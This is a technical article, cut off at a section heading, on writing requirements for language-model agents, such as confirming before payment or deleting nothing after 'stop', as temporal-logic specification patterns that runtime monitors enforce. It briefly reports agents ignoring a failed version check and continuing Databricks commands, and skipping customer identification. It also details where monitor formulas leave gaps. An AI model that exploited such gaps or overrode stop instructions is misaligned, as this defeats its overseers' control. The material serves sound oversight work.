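# Property specification patterns applied to the requirements of language-model agents

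## What are specification patterns, and what is in the catalogue?

A specification pattern is a reusable form for a requirement on what happens during a run of a system, and in what order. Examples are "A never happens", "B happens only after A" and "whenever A happens, B follows", where the user fills in A and B. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett published a catalogue of these patterns in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), which revised a first version from the year before. They wrote for engineers who wanted to check requirements on hardware, communication protocols, avionics and operating systems automatically.

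People now write very similar requirements for language-model agents. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools in a loop until it finishes or someone stops it. For example, a shop that lets an agent spend money wants it to ask before it pays, and a user who lets an agent tidy a mailbox wants it to delete nothing after the word "stop". Both requirements concern the order of events, so a catalogue of such requirements should cover them, but whether it does depends on exact definitions, starting with what counts as a run.

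### A run as a trace

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a desk lamp for at most 40 euros. The agent's run then goes as follows.

| Event | What happens | Proposition |
|--|--|--|
| 1 | The agent searches the shop for desk lamps | search |
| 2 | The agent searches again with a price limit | search |
| 3 | The agent requests a price with delivery and gets 34 euros | quote |
| 4 | The agent sends the user the offer and asks whether to buy | message |
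| 5 | The user answers yes | confirm |
| 6 | The agent pays 34 euros | pay |
| 7 | The agent sends the user the order number | message |

An event is one recorded step of a run, either a tool call with its result or a message from the user. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a program or service. The trace is the finite sequence of all events in a run, numbered from the first event after the user's opening request, which sets the task. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking how agents use tools, formally defines a trace in a similar way, as a finite sequence of tool calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. The trace defined here also includes user messages, because rules about confirmation depend on what the user said.

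A proposition is a named yes-or-no test on a single event. "Pay" is true of event 6 and false of the other six. The test can check the arguments or the result as well as the tool's name. "Pays more than 30 euros" is also true of event 6, so one event can make several propositions true. Comparisons with a fixed number add no real difficulty. *Consistency of Property Specification Patterns with Boolean and Constrained Numerical Signals* (Narizzano, Pulina and colleagues, 2017) shows how to turn requirements on a robot arm, such as a joint angle that must never exceed 170 degrees, into ordinary true-or-false propositions. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a language whose rules can also refer to the outputs of earlier calls and to the state a tool is in at that moment.

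"The user confirmed" is harder to test than any of these, because someone has to decide whether a reply like "sounds good, though maybe in blue" counts as a yes. The logic can't be used to decide this, since it assumes that the truth of each proposition at each event has already been determined.

### The operators

Linear temporal logic (LTL), which goes back to Amir Pnueli's work in 1977, is a notation for statements about sequences. Pnueli's sequences never end, which suits an operating system. An agent's run does end, and for that case the usual definition is the one that De Giacomo and Vardi, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2013), gave for LTLf, where the f stands for finite. A formula is true or false at a particular event, and it is true of a trace if it is true at event 1. The signs ¬, ∧, ∨ and → stand for not, and, or, and if-then. The temporal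 operators are these:

- G A (always): A is true at this event and at every later one. G ¬refund is true of the lamp run, which contains no refund. G search is false, because event 3 is a quote.
- F A (eventually): A is true at this event or at some later one. F pay is true of the lamp run and F refund is false.
- X A (next): there is a next event, and A is true at it. X search is true at event 1. At event 7, X A is false whatever A is.
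- WX A (weak next): if there is a next event, A is true at it. At event 7, WX A is true whatever A is.
- A U B (until): B is true at this event or a later one, and A is true at every event before that. Search U quote is true of the lamp run, since two searches lead up to the quote. ¬refund U cancel is false, because no cancellation ever comes.
- A W B (weak until): A is true until B occurs, or to the end if B never occurs. ¬refund W cancel is therefore true. So is ¬pay W confirm: there is no payment in events 1 to 4, and event 5 is the confirmation.

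G, F, U and W all take in the present event, so "eventually" covers "now".

The two versions of "next" differ only at the last event, and this difference causes mistakes. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali, in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces* (2014), examined Declare, a language for modelling business processes whose patterns derive from the Dwyer catalogue. One Declare pattern forbids two tasks from coming directly after one another. Its published formula used the strong X, so on a finite trace it also forbade a run from ending with the first task. Nobody had intended this, and no description of Declare mentioned it. The same mistake is easy to make with an agent requirement such as "no two payments in a row". If the requirement is written as G(pay → X ¬pay) and the lamp run had stopped after event 6, the formula would be false even though the agent paid only once. G(pay → WX ¬pay) gives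 the right answer.

G F message also changes meaning on finite runs, as De Giacomo and Vardi point out. Over an endless sequence, it means that messages never stop coming. Over a finite one, it means only that the last event is a message, and F G message means the same. Both formulas are true of the lamp run because its last event, event 7, is a message, regardless of how often the agent reported back.

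Notation varies between sources. Logicians often write □, ◇ and ○ for G, F and X, and the catalogue's web pages use [], <> and o. *The Temporal Logic Synthesis Format TLSF v1.2* (2023), which describes a file format for tools that work on temporal formulas, uses X for *weak* next and X[!] for strong next. *LeanLTL* (2025), which covers several of these logics for the proof assistant Lean, marks both versions with a superscript. A formula copied from one tool into another can therefore change meaning at the last event without any visible error.

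### Why the catalogue exists

The notation is small, and people still get it wrong. By the late 1990s there were good model checkers, programs that search all the possible behaviours of a finite model of a system for a violation of some requirement. Most of them ran without expert help. Few developers used them, and Dwyer and colleagues put much of the blame on the step before the tool runs, in which the user has to state the requirement in the tool's own language. Their example is an elevator that, between a call from a floor and the opening of its doors there, may arrive at that floor at most twice. In LTL this becomes:

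```
G((call ∧ F open) →
  ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
    ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
      ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
        ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨
          (¬atfloor U open))))))))))
```

The sentence is easy to follow, but writing the formula correctly takes practice, and so does noticing that it is wrong. The three authors gathered 555 specifications from papers, colleagues and students to see how many fitted their patterns, and 92% did. About ten of the formulas were plainly wrong, because they either did not match the accompanying prose or made no sense.

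The remedy came from software design, where collections of "design patterns" already recorded proven solutions to recurring problems. An entry in the specification catalogue has the same layout. It gives the pattern's name and intent, which for precedence is that one event is a necessary precondition of another. It then provides formulas in LTL, computation tree logic (which describes branching futures instead of single sequences) and quantified regular expressions, with two more formalisms added by 1999. It also lists known uses, such as a lock that a system grants only after a request, and relations to other entries. A user finds the entry that fits, copies the formula for their tool and replaces its letters with their own events. The elevator requirement can then be described as "bounded existence, at most two, between call and open".

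Dwyer and colleagues chose patterns for the catalogue because people often need them, and did not aim for the smallest set of forms or a complete one. They believed that patterns would help people write specifications faster and get them right more often, but they had not tested this in an experiment with human subjects and had only impressions from a master's course that one of them taught.

### The patterns

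*The Patterns*, the overview page of the catalogue's website, sorts the entries into two groups. Occurrence patterns concern whether something happens, and order patterns concern the order in which things happen. The table lists the four occurrence patterns first, then the order patterns. Its formulas come from another page of the site, *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL*, with G, F and X replacing the typewriter signs. They are the versions for a requirement that covers the whole run.

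| Pattern | Meaning | Formula for the whole run | An agent rule of this form |
|--|--|--|--|
| Absence | P never occurs | G ¬P | The agent never issues a refund |
| Universality | P is true of every event | G P | Every event concerns the signed-in customer's account |
| Existence | P occurs at least once | F P | The agent sends the user at least one message |
| Bounded existence | P occurs at most k times (here 2) | ¬P W (P W (¬P W (P W G ¬P))) | The agent requests at most two quotes |
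| Precedence | P occurs only if S has occurred | ¬P W S | The agent pays only after the user confirms |
| Response | Whenever P occurs, S follows | G(P → F S) | After every payment the agent messages the user |
| Precedence chain | P occurs only after S and then T | F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P ∧ X(¬P U T))) | The agent pays only after a quote and then a confirmation |
| Response chain | Whenever P occurs, S and then T follow | G(P → F(S ∧ X F T)) | After every payment the agent saves the receipt and then messages the user |

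The lamp run obeys all of these rules except the last, since the agent never saved a receipt.

Several entries have easily missed details that matter for agents. Bounded existence, for example, has "exactly k" and "at least k" forms as well as "at most k", and the "at most" formula counts the times P *becomes* true. This works for an elevator, which has arrived once however many steps it stays at the floor. But if an agent requests three quotes in direct succession, the formula counts one request instead of three. The pattern has a poor reputation even among people who like the catalogue. In *Events in Property Patterns*, Chechik and Păun extended five of the patterns to cover changes in the values of variables, but left this one out as too convoluted to be useful. Debian's *patterns.pml*, a file of the catalogue's formulas for the model checker SPIN, has the comment "tends to be complex"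 beside this pattern.

Precedence in the 1999 paper requires S to come strictly before P. The web formula ¬P W S is weaker, because it is also true if a single event is both S and P, such as a payment call with a confirmation flag among its arguments. According to the 1999 entry, neither precedence nor response requires a one-to-one match between occurrences. Two payments followed by one message satisfy the response rule in the table, and one confirmation followed by two payments satisfies the precedence rule.

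The precedence chain above has two causes and one effect. Another version has one cause and two effects, so S followed by T may occur only if P came before. A response chain can likewise have two triggers and one response, for example "once a quote and then a confirmation have come, a payment follows". Other variants forbid some event Z between the links of the chain.

Dwyer and colleagues meant these formulas for endless sequences, but most of them also work for runs that end. De Giacomo and colleagues tested a shortcut for reusing tools built for endless sequences, which extends a finished run with an "end" event that repeats forever and makes every other proposition false. Existence, response and precedence formulas still work unchanged with this shortcut, but universality formulas do not. G P is false of the extended sequence even if P was true of every real event, so a checker built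 on this shortcut would report every plain universality rule as broken. The problem does not arise under the LTLf definitions, because G stops at the last event.

Later versions of the catalogue attach an English sentence to each pattern for readers who do not know the logic. Narizzano and colleagues give this sentence for the response pattern: "It is always the case that if P holds, then S eventually holds." An agent's owner who cannot read the formula G(P → F S) can use the sentence to check whether somebody picked the wrong pattern.

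### The scopes

Few rules cover a whole run, so every pattern has a scope, the stretch of the trace in which it must hold. The catalogue has five scopes. In the drawing below, # marks the events inside each scope when Q occurs at events 3 and 8 and R occurs at event 6.

```
event             1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
occurs            .  .  Q  .  .  R  .  Q  .  .

global            #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
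before R          #  #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
after Q           .  .  #  #  #  #  #  #  #  #
between Q and R   .  .  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .
after Q until R   .  .  #  #  #  .  .  #  #  #
```

The global scope is the whole trace. "Before R" runs up to the first R, and "after Q" runs from the first Q to the end. *Property Specification Scopes*, the web page that defines the scopes, uses the first occurrence because it matched the specifications encountered, but notes that the last could be used instead. "Between Q and R" covers each stretch that a Q opens and an R closes. "After Q until R" also covers a stretch that a Q opens and no R closes, so it includes events 8 to 10.

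In the drawing, as in the published formulas, a scope includes its opening event and excludes its closing event, which can be seen in the formulas for universality.

```
between Q and R:    G((Q ∧ ¬R ∧ F R) → (P U R))
after Q until R:    G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (P W R))
```

At event 3 in the drawing, Q is true and an R is still to come, so P has to be true from event 3 through event 5. R is true at event 6, so P may be false there. At event 8, Q is true again but no R follows. The condition F R in the "between" formula therefore fails, and P may be false at events 8 to 10 under that formula. The after-until formula lacks that condition and uses the weak until, so P has to be true at all three events. An event where both Q and R are true doesn't start a new stretch where P has to be true, because of the ¬R.

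Dwyer and colleagues chose this convention because such scopes are fairly easy to encode and because nearly all the limited specifications in their collection followed it. Users can change either end, and sometimes should, but doing so is fiddly. Chechik and Păun describe adapting one formula, for absence between two events, to their setting. The obvious substitution was wrong, and so were two successive repairs, each because of how the formula behaved when two things happened at the same step. In a formalism where two events can never coincide, this problem does not arise, and the scope is open at both ends. Agent traces fall between these cases, because two tool calls never share a position but one event can satisfy two propositions, as when a user writes "stop, and delete the draft" in one message.

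If a scope's delimiters never occur, the requirement counts as true. Any run without an R therefore satisfies a rule that must hold "before R". This is harmless if R is the action the rule is meant to guard, such as a payment. But if R is only a usual closing step, such as a log-out call, the rule does not apply to an agent that skips the log-out.

Scopes multiply the catalogue's size. Narizzano and colleagues, with a slightly longer list of patterns, arrive at 55 combinations of pattern and scope.

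### Safety properties and obligations

How useful a pattern is during a run depends on when its violation can be detected. A safety property is a requirement that, if violated, is certain to be violated by some point in the run. A monitor, a program outside the model that checks each event against the rules, can therefore block the violating step.

An obligation requires the agent to do something later. It can stay unfulfilled until the run ends, so a monitor has no earlier step to block as the violation.

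The standard example of a safety property is absence. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) explains that someone watching for a forbidden state can stop as soon as the system reaches it, because nothing afterwards can undo the violation. *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces* (2022) contrasts G ¬P with the reverse case, F P, which is permanently satisfied once P has occurred and undetermined until then. Dwyer and colleagues count absence, universality and precedence, in their global form, as safety properties. "At most k" and the precedence chain are also safety properties, since one quote too many or a payment made too early violates them immediately. Existence, response and the response chain are obligations. In the older classification by Zohar Manna and Amir Pnueli, as the lecture slides *Specification Checking* list it, an "obligation" is instead a formula of the form G q ∨ F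 p.

A scope can move a requirement from one class to the other. "The agent sends the user a message" is an obligation, and a monitor can only wait for it to be met. In the scope "before pay", the catalogue's formula for it is ¬pay W (message ∧ ¬pay), which becomes false as soon as a payment occurs with no message before it. A monitor can enforce this by holding back the payment. Unless a single event can be both a message and a payment, the formula is equivalent to precedence, ¬pay W message, so a rule worded as a duty can turn out to be a precondition.

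## How is "get confirmation before paying" written as a pattern?

In the catalogue, "the agent pays only after the user confirms" is a precedence pattern with global scope, written ¬pay W confirm. Four short runs of the shopping agent show how much of the rule this formula captures. In the last run, "change" means any event that alters the contents of the cart.

```
no confirmation    quote  pay
one payment        quote  confirm  pay
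second payment     quote  confirm  pay  pay
changed cart       quote  confirm  change  pay
```

The formula is false for the run without a confirmation, because event 2 is a payment and no confirmation comes before it. It is true for the other three runs, but this is correct only for the run with one payment. In the next run, a user who agreed to buy one lamp has paid for two, and in the last run, the user has paid for a cart they never agreed to. The formula allows both because it restricts payments only until the first confirmation. After that, the agent may pay any number of times, for anything.

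The precedence pattern does not require a separate confirmation for each payment. *Precedence Property Pattern*, the catalogue's page for this entry, gives an example with the same gap. In a system that grants a resource only in response to a request, one request is enough to satisfy the pattern for any number of grants.

Some preconditions should work this way. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* takes a rule from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, under which the agent must establish who the user is before it does anything else. Doing that once is enough for the whole conversation. Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026), in *MENTOR*, which describes a monitor that blocks wrong tool calls and suggests better ones, have a similar rule for a travel agent that must look up a distance before it books:

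```
¬(booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y)) W checked_distance(x, y)
```

x and y are the origin and the destination. The monitor tracks each pair separately, so looking up the route from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. One lookup permits every later booking on the same route, which is fine because the distance stays the same. A user's consent to one purchase, however, does not cover later purchases.

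### Renewing and cancelling a confirmation

To give every payment its own confirmation, add a renewal formula:

```
G(pay → WX(¬pay W confirm))
```

Each payment restarts the precedence requirement from the next event. In the run with a second payment, the payment at event 3 restarts it at event 4. Event 4 is another payment with no new confirmation, so the formula is false. The original ¬pay W confirm is still needed, because the renewal formula only takes effect after a payment and is therefore true of the run with no confirmation. The "next" has to be the weak one, as in "no two payments in a row", or every run that ends with a payment would fail.

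The changed cart needs a cancellation formula:

```
G(change → (¬pay W confirm))
```

Now a change to the cart also restarts the requirement, so the agent needs a confirmation after the change. In the last run, the change is event 3 and the payment is event 4, with no confirmation between them.

| Run | Precedence alone | With renewal | With renewal and cancellation |
|--|--|--|--|
| no confirmation | false | false | false |
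| one payment | true | true | true |
| second payment | true | false | false |
| changed cart | true | true | false |

All three formulas are safety properties, and a monitor can enforce them together with a single bit that records whether the agent has a confirmation it can still use. A confirmation sets the bit, and a payment or a change clears it. The monitor blocks payments while the bit is clear. Under precedence alone, a confirmation sets the bit and nothing clears it afterward.

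With a single bit, the monitor cannot record more than one unused confirmation. Suppose the user agrees to a lamp, then to a bulb, and the agent pays for the two orders one after the other. The monitor blocks the second payment, although the user wanted both. A separate copy of the rule for each order, like the travel agent's copy for each route, solves this if the monitor can tell which order a confirmation belongs to. LTLf cannot express the rule that payments never outnumber confirmations, because every LTLf formula corresponds to a machine with a fixed number of states, which cannot keep a count that may grow without limit.

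"Yes, but make it two lamps" is both a confirmation and a change. W is satisfied as soon as its right-hand side is true, so the cancellation formula holds at that event and the agent may pay at once. If the agent should come back with the new total before paying, the formula needs a weak next here as well: G(change → WX(¬pay W confirm)).

Whoever writes the rule also has to decide what counts as a "change". A substituted item or a new delivery address probably does. If the price rises in the shop's database while the agent waits, no event appears in the trace, so the old confirmation remains valid under the rule until a new quote shows the new price.

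### Why copying the catalogue's formula fails

The renewal requirement can also be put as "no payment after a payment until a confirmation". That sounds like an entry in the catalogue, absence in the after-until scope, whose formula is G((Q ∧ ¬R) → (¬P W R)). With "pay" as both the opening event Q and the forbidden event P, it becomes:

```
G((pay ∧ ¬confirm) → (¬pay W confirm))
```

In the run with one payment, ¬pay W confirm has to be true at event 3, but it is false there because event 3 is a payment and not a confirmation. The catalogue's scopes include their opening event, so the payment that opens the scope breaks the rule. The formula amounts to G(pay → confirm), which is false of all four runs. A monitor that enforced it would stop the agent from buying anything unless the payment call itself counted as a confirmation.

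This mistake shows up in the first test, whereas plain precedence passes every test in which the agent buys one item and the cart doesn't change.

The renewal formula fixes this by opening the scope one event later, with WX, and dropping the ¬confirm. In some shops the payment call carries a confirmation flag, which makes it both a payment and a confirmation. If the ¬confirm stayed, such a call would not open a scope, and the agent could then make a second payment without any flag. The cancellation formula is equivalent to the unmodified catalogue entry, because the event that opens its scope is a change and the event it forbids is a payment.

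Whether the copied rule works depends on the notation. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which describes another monitor for agents, defines an "until" form that forbids a bad step after a trigger until something resolves it. The forbidden stretch begins after the trigger, so with "pay" as both trigger and bad step, and "confirm" as the resolving step, the form correctly requires a new confirmation before each further payment. *VIGIL*'s precedence form needs only some earlier matching event, so like the catalogue's it lets one confirmation cover every later payment.

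### DECLARE and its precedence family

Researchers on business processes had already given one-for-one precedence its own pattern in DECLARE, a language that describes a process by constraints on its runs and allows anything they do not rule out. Di Ciccio and Montali (2022) name DECLARE as one of two prominent languages of this kind, and Chiariello, Fionda and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Encoding of Declare Constraints in ASP*, call it the one most commonly used in process mining, the analysis of event logs from companies' systems. DECLARE calls its patterns templates and interprets them over finite traces, because a business case such as a customer complaint comes to an end. It usually assumes that exactly one activity happens at each event.

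The alternate precedence template adds renewal to precedence, so each payment needs a new confirmation. With "confirm" and "pay" filled in, Chiariello and colleagues give its formula as ¬pay W confirm together with G(pay → WX(¬pay W confirm)). They took their table from the 2014 paper by De Giacomo and colleagues, but had to edit the formulas for alternate precedence and a related template to match what people in the field understood the templates to mean.

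Barbaro, Varricchione and colleagues (2025), in *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells*, write alternate precedence with operators that look backwards. Y A ("yesterday") is true if there is a previous event and A is true at it. A S B ("since") is true if B is true now or was true at some earlier event, and A has been true at every event after that. The rule for payments is then:

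```
G(pay → Y(¬pay S confirm))
```

Each payment needs an earlier confirmation with no payment in between. This agrees with the forward-looking version as long as no event is both a payment and a confirmation. Cancellation fits into the same line:

```
G(pay → Y((¬pay ∧ ¬change) S confirm))
```

This complete rule stays close to the English sentence. Each payment needs an earlier confirmation, with no payment or change in between.

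DECLARE also has a "branched" version, in which a set of activities can take the place of one. This helps when an agent has two tools that move money, say "pay" and "transfer". If each tool has its own alternate-precedence rule, the run confirm, pay, transfer satisfies both rules, because neither tool runs twice. The run violates a single rule for the set {pay, transfer}, because there is no new confirmation between the payment and the transfer.

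A stricter pattern, chain precedence, requires the confirmation to be the event immediately before the payment. It is unrelated to the catalogue's precedence chain, despite the similar name.

| Form | Where | Formula | What a confirmation permits |
|--|--|--|--|
| Precedence | both | ¬pay W confirm | Every later payment |
| Alternate precedence | DECLARE | (¬pay W confirm) ∧ G(pay → WX(¬pay W confirm)) | The next payment, however late |
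| Chain precedence | DECLARE | ¬pay ∧ G(X pay → confirm) | A payment at the very next event |
| Precedence chain | catalogue | F pay → (¬pay U (quote ∧ ¬pay ∧ X(¬pay U confirm))) | Every later payment, if a quote came first |

Chain precedence gives the right answer on all four runs without a cancellation formula, because nothing can come between the confirmation and the payment. It also forbids harmless steps between them, so if the agent checks that the lamp is still in stock after the user says yes, it has to ask again before paying. The ¬pay at the start of the formula is easy to leave out. *Time to Reason* (2026) lists chain precedence as G(X B → A) alone, which is true of a run whose first event is a payment, because there is no earlier event at which the formula could fail.

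The catalogue has scopes, which these templates lack, and the cancellation formula needs one. Renewal has its own template in DECLARE but no entry in the catalogue. Neither collection therefore has a single pattern for the whole rule.

One of the catalogue's scoped formulas is risky to copy. Suppose the rule is that once the agent has selected the company card, it needs a confirmation before it pays. That is precedence in the scope "after card". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives G ¬Q ∨ F(Q ∧ (¬P W S)), which becomes:

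```
G ¬card ∨ F(card ∧ (¬pay W confirm))
```

The scope should start the first time the agent selects the card, but F is satisfied by *any* such time. In the run card, pay, card, the agent pays without asking, yet the formula is true because the agent selects the card again at event 3 and no payment follows. A monitor would not block the payment either, because a later card event could still make the formula true, so the violation is not yet certain when the agent pays. Replacing the part that begins with F with ¬card U (card ∧ (¬pay W confirm)) makes the scope start at the first card event. The same web page uses this approach for the precedence chain.

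### Quote, then confirm, then pay

A confirmation means little if the user has not yet seen a price. The catalogue's precedence chain with two causes covers this case, and the last formula in the table above applies it to the shopping agent. The formula is true of the run quote, confirm, pay but false of confirm, quote, pay, because in the second run no confirmation comes between the quote and the payment.

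The chain formula works better here than two ordinary precedence rules, "confirm only after a quote" and "pay only after a confirm", because only a payment can violate it. A customer can break the first of the two rules by writing "yes, go ahead" before seeing a price, and a monitor can block the agent's calls but not the customer's messages. Under the chain formula, an early yes does no harm, and the agent just needs another one after the quote before paying.

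The chain has the same weakness as plain precedence, though, because its demands end at the first payment. It even ignores a new price. Suppose the agent gets a quote of 34 euros, the user says yes, and a second quote comes back at 39 euros. The chain formula lets the agent pay. If every payment should have its own quote and its own confirmation, and a new quote should cancel an old yes, the backward-looking operators give:

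```
G(pay → Y((¬pay ∧ ¬change ∧ ¬quote) S
          (confirm ∧ Y((¬pay ∧ ¬change) S quote))))
```

The pattern is easiest to read backwards from the payment. The payment must follow a confirmation, with no other payment, change or quote in between. That confirmation must follow a quote, with no payment or change in between. The lamp run with the 34-euro offer passes, but a run where the price went up after the confirmation fails.

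The catalogue's other precedence chain, with one cause and two effects, suits an agent that may read customer records and may send mail outside the company, but needs approval to do both in that order. The formula F(read ∧ X F send) → (¬read U approve) requires the approval to come before the first *read*, so it is false for the run read, approve, send. An agent that reads one record before approval therefore can't send outside mail for the rest of the run, even if it gets approval later. If the approval is meant to cover the sending, absence in the after-until scope fits better: G(read → (¬send W approve)). This formula is false for the run approve, read, send, because the approval comes before the reading, while the chain formula is true for it. According to *Precedence Chain Property Pattern*, one enabling event is enough for any number of later sequences.

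### A check that ran and a check that succeeded

In all these formulas, "confirm" means that the user said yes. Many preconditions are instead checks that the agent runs itself, and these can fail. Li and colleagues report a case from a bundle of skills for Databricks, a data platform. A skill is a package of instructions and scripts that an agent loads for a kind of task. The core skill tells the agent to stop at once, without attempting workarounds, if the Databricks command-line program is missing or older than version 0.292.0. Other skills in the bundle tell the agent to run commands, such as the one that deploys a project, without mentioning the version requirement. In the run they examined, the agent checked the version, got a result that did not meet the requirement, and carried on with Databricks commands.

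Whether this run breaks a precedence rule depends on how the proposition is defined. If "check" is true of any event that runs the version check, the run satisfies ¬deploy W check, because the check came first. If "check_ok" is true only of a version check whose result shows 0.292.0 or later, the first deployment violates ¬deploy W check_ok. Li and colleagues use the second definition, and their monitor flagged the command. They had replaced the external programs with stand-ins that only log calls, so no real deployment took place.

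The rule should test the check's output, because a program that prints an old version number still ends without an error. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* does this in its rule for looking up an order. The earlier call that finds the user by email counts only if its result is not the error "user not found", the user it found owns the order, and the order exists. In the run that motivates the rule, an agent guarded by DynaGuard, a language model that judges outputs against a policy, looked up a customer's order without identifying the customer at all. A rule that only required the call would have caught that agent, but not one that tried to identify the customer, got an error and went ahead anyway. The travel rule of Anand and colleagues, as they define it, can fail in the same way, because checked_distance is true of the call whatever it returns.

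The protected commands also have to exclude the check itself. Read strictly, the rule "Every Databricks command needs an earlier successful version check" forbids the version check if that check is a Databricks command, because no successful check can come before the first one.

A later failure doesn't cancel an earlier success either, unless the rule provides for it. "Merge only after the tests pass" has the form ¬merge W tests_pass, which lets an agent pass the tests, rewrite the code and merge without retesting. The rule needs the same cancellation as the shopping cart, G(edit → (¬merge W tests_pass)), so that after every edit the agent can't merge until the tests pass again.

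Precedence on a successful check is also weaker than the Databricks skill's instruction, "Stop immediately and do not attempt workarounds." Under precedence, an agent can continue if it updates the program, checks again and gets a good result, which the instruction arguably forbids unless the user steps in.

Under the renewal formula, a declined card uses up the confirmation, so the agent has to ask again before it retries. To avoid this, the formula can require a new confirmation after every payment attempt except a declined one: G((pay ∧ ¬declined) → WX(¬pay W confirm)). This is safer than requiring one only after a clear success. If a call times out, the payment may have gone through, and the success-only rule would let the agent pay again without asking.

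### What precedence does not demand

None of these formulas requires a payment. ¬pay W confirm is true of a run in which the user confirms and the agent then does nothing. Renewal and cancellation don't change this, because they only add occasions on which the agent may not pay. An agent that never calls a tool satisfies every precedence rule on tool calls.

Anand and colleagues found that agents given their travel task sometimes never booked anything, and that the distance rule was true of those runs. They therefore added a separate requirement that a booking succeed before the run ends, F(booked_train_ok(x, y) ∨ booked_flight_ok(x, y)), where the "ok" propositions are true only of booking calls whose results confirm success.

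Replacing the weak until with the strong one, ¬pay U confirm, would require a confirmation to occur at some point, but the user decides whether to confirm. Every run in which the user looks at the price and says no would count as a violation by the agent, so the change does not supply the missing duty.

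## How is "delete nothing after the user says stop" written as a pattern?

"Delete nothing after the user says stop" is an absence rule that takes effect partway through a run. Absence over the whole run is the easiest pattern to enforce, because the monitor needs no memory and refuses every call that would make the forbidden proposition true. Often the owner can enforce it without a monitor by withholding a tool, since an agent without a refund tool never issues a refund. The owner can't withhold the delete tool here, because the agent needs it until the user says stop.

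Absence rules often have a scope other than global. In the survey by Dwyer and colleagues, 73 of the 511 specifications that matched a pattern had such a scope, and 44 of those 73 were absence rules. The most common scope among the 44 was "between", with 18, but it is the wrong scope for a stop rule. Another 12 used "after", 9 used "after-until" and 5 used "before".

Suppose a user lets an agent tidy a mailbox. "Stop" is true of a user message that tells the agent to stop, "resume" is true of one that lets it go on, and "delete" is true of a call that deletes mail. (Recognising a stop in free text is a separate problem, which the logic takes as solved.) The catalogue then offers three formulas:

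```
after:        G(stop → G ¬delete)
after-until:  G((stop ∧ ¬resume) → (¬delete W resume))
between:      G((stop ∧ ¬resume ∧ F resume) → (¬delete U resume))
```

Three short runs are enough to tell them apart. "End" is a final event that is irrelevant to the rule, such as a closing message.

```
never resumed      stop  delete  end
resumed too late   stop  delete  resume
resumed first      stop  resume  delete
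```

| Run | After | After-until | Between |
|--|--|--|--|
| never resumed | false | false | true |
| resumed too late | false | false | false, but only certain at event 3 |
| resumed first | false | true | true |

The "after" formula is false for all three runs. Once the user has said stop, no later message can make a deletion acceptable, so the agent breaks the rule even if the user has told it to carry on. The after-until formula's results match how most users would judge the runs. The "between" formula is true for a run in which the user says stop and the agent deletes mail anyway.

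### Why "between" cannot stop a deletion

In the run that never resumes, the stop opens a stretch that no resume closes, so the "between" formula ignores it. The catalogue's website, Specification Patterns, also gives these rules as regular expressions, which show how small the difference is. The two expressions are identical except for the part that describes a last stop with no resume after it:

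```
between:      (stop; [- resume]*)?
after-until:  (stop; [- delete, resume]*)?
```

The square brackets stand for any event except those listed, the star for any number of such events, and the question mark for an optional part. "Between" rules out only a resume in this last stretch, while "after-until" also rules out a deletion.

The run that resumes too late is a problem for a monitor. When the agent asks to delete at event 2, the formula is not yet violated, because the user may never say "go on", so the monitor has no ground for blocking the call. When the user resumes at event 3, the violation becomes certain, but the mail is already gone. The user's own message completes the violation, and the monitor can't block that message and has no reason to. The formula is still a safety property, but that helps a monitor only if the agent takes the violating step.

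A cautious monitor could block any deletion that might later become a violation. Because the user can resume at any time, this includes every deletion after a stop. The monitor would therefore block exactly what the after-until formula forbids, so the owner may as well write that formula.

This weakness mattered less to the engineers in the survey. If a system can delete after a stop and a resume can still follow, a model checker finds the run with the resume, but a monitor checks only one run, which may not include a resume.

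"Between" works well when the closing event is a call by the agent. Take the shop rule that the cart must not change between the user's confirmation and the payment. If the cart does change, the monitor can hold back the payment, and if no payment ever comes, the change did no harm. The catalogue's formula is slightly too strict for this, though. In the run confirm, change, confirm, pay, the first confirmation opens a scope that contains the change, so the formula is false even though the agent asked again. Cabrera Castillos, Dadeau and colleagues (2013), in *A Compositional Automata-based Semantics for Property Patterns*, add a scope that starts at the *last* opening event before the closing one. In LTLf the cart rule with that scope is:

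```
G((confirm ∧ X(¬confirm U pay)) → (¬change U pay))
```

This is true of the run with the second confirmation and false of confirm, change, pay.

### Which wording needs which scope

| What the user says | Pattern and scope | Formula |
|--|--|--|
| "Stop, and delete nothing more today" | Absence, after stop | G(stop → G ¬delete) |
| "Stop until I tell you to go on" | Absence, after stop until resume | G((stop ∧ ¬resume) → (¬delete W resume)) |
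| "Delete nothing until I approve" | Precedence, global | ¬delete W approve |

A bare "stop" fits either of the first two rows. Under "after", the user has to start a new run to delete more mail. Under "after-until", anything that counts as a resume lifts the ban, including a misread message. "After" is the safer default for deletions that can't be undone, but it soon becomes a nuisance for routine tidying.

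In the third row, the ban starts with the run, so it needs no opening event. The precedence formula is false as soon as the first unapproved deletion occurs. The words "delete nothing *before* I approve" suggest a different entry, absence in the scope "before approve". *Property Pattern Mappings for LTL* gives its formula as F R → (¬P U R), which becomes F approve → (¬delete U approve). Like every "before" rule, it is true of a run in which the closing event never occurs, so an agent that empties the mailbox without asking satisfies it as long as nobody approves the deletion afterwards.

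Replacing W with U in the after-until formula also changes the rule. The notes on Specification Patterns call the result, G(stop → (¬delete U resume)), a constrained response. It requires a resume after every stop, with no deletion in between. As with ¬pay U confirm, the agent would then break the rule whenever the user doesn't reply.

### Repeated stops, and who may lift them

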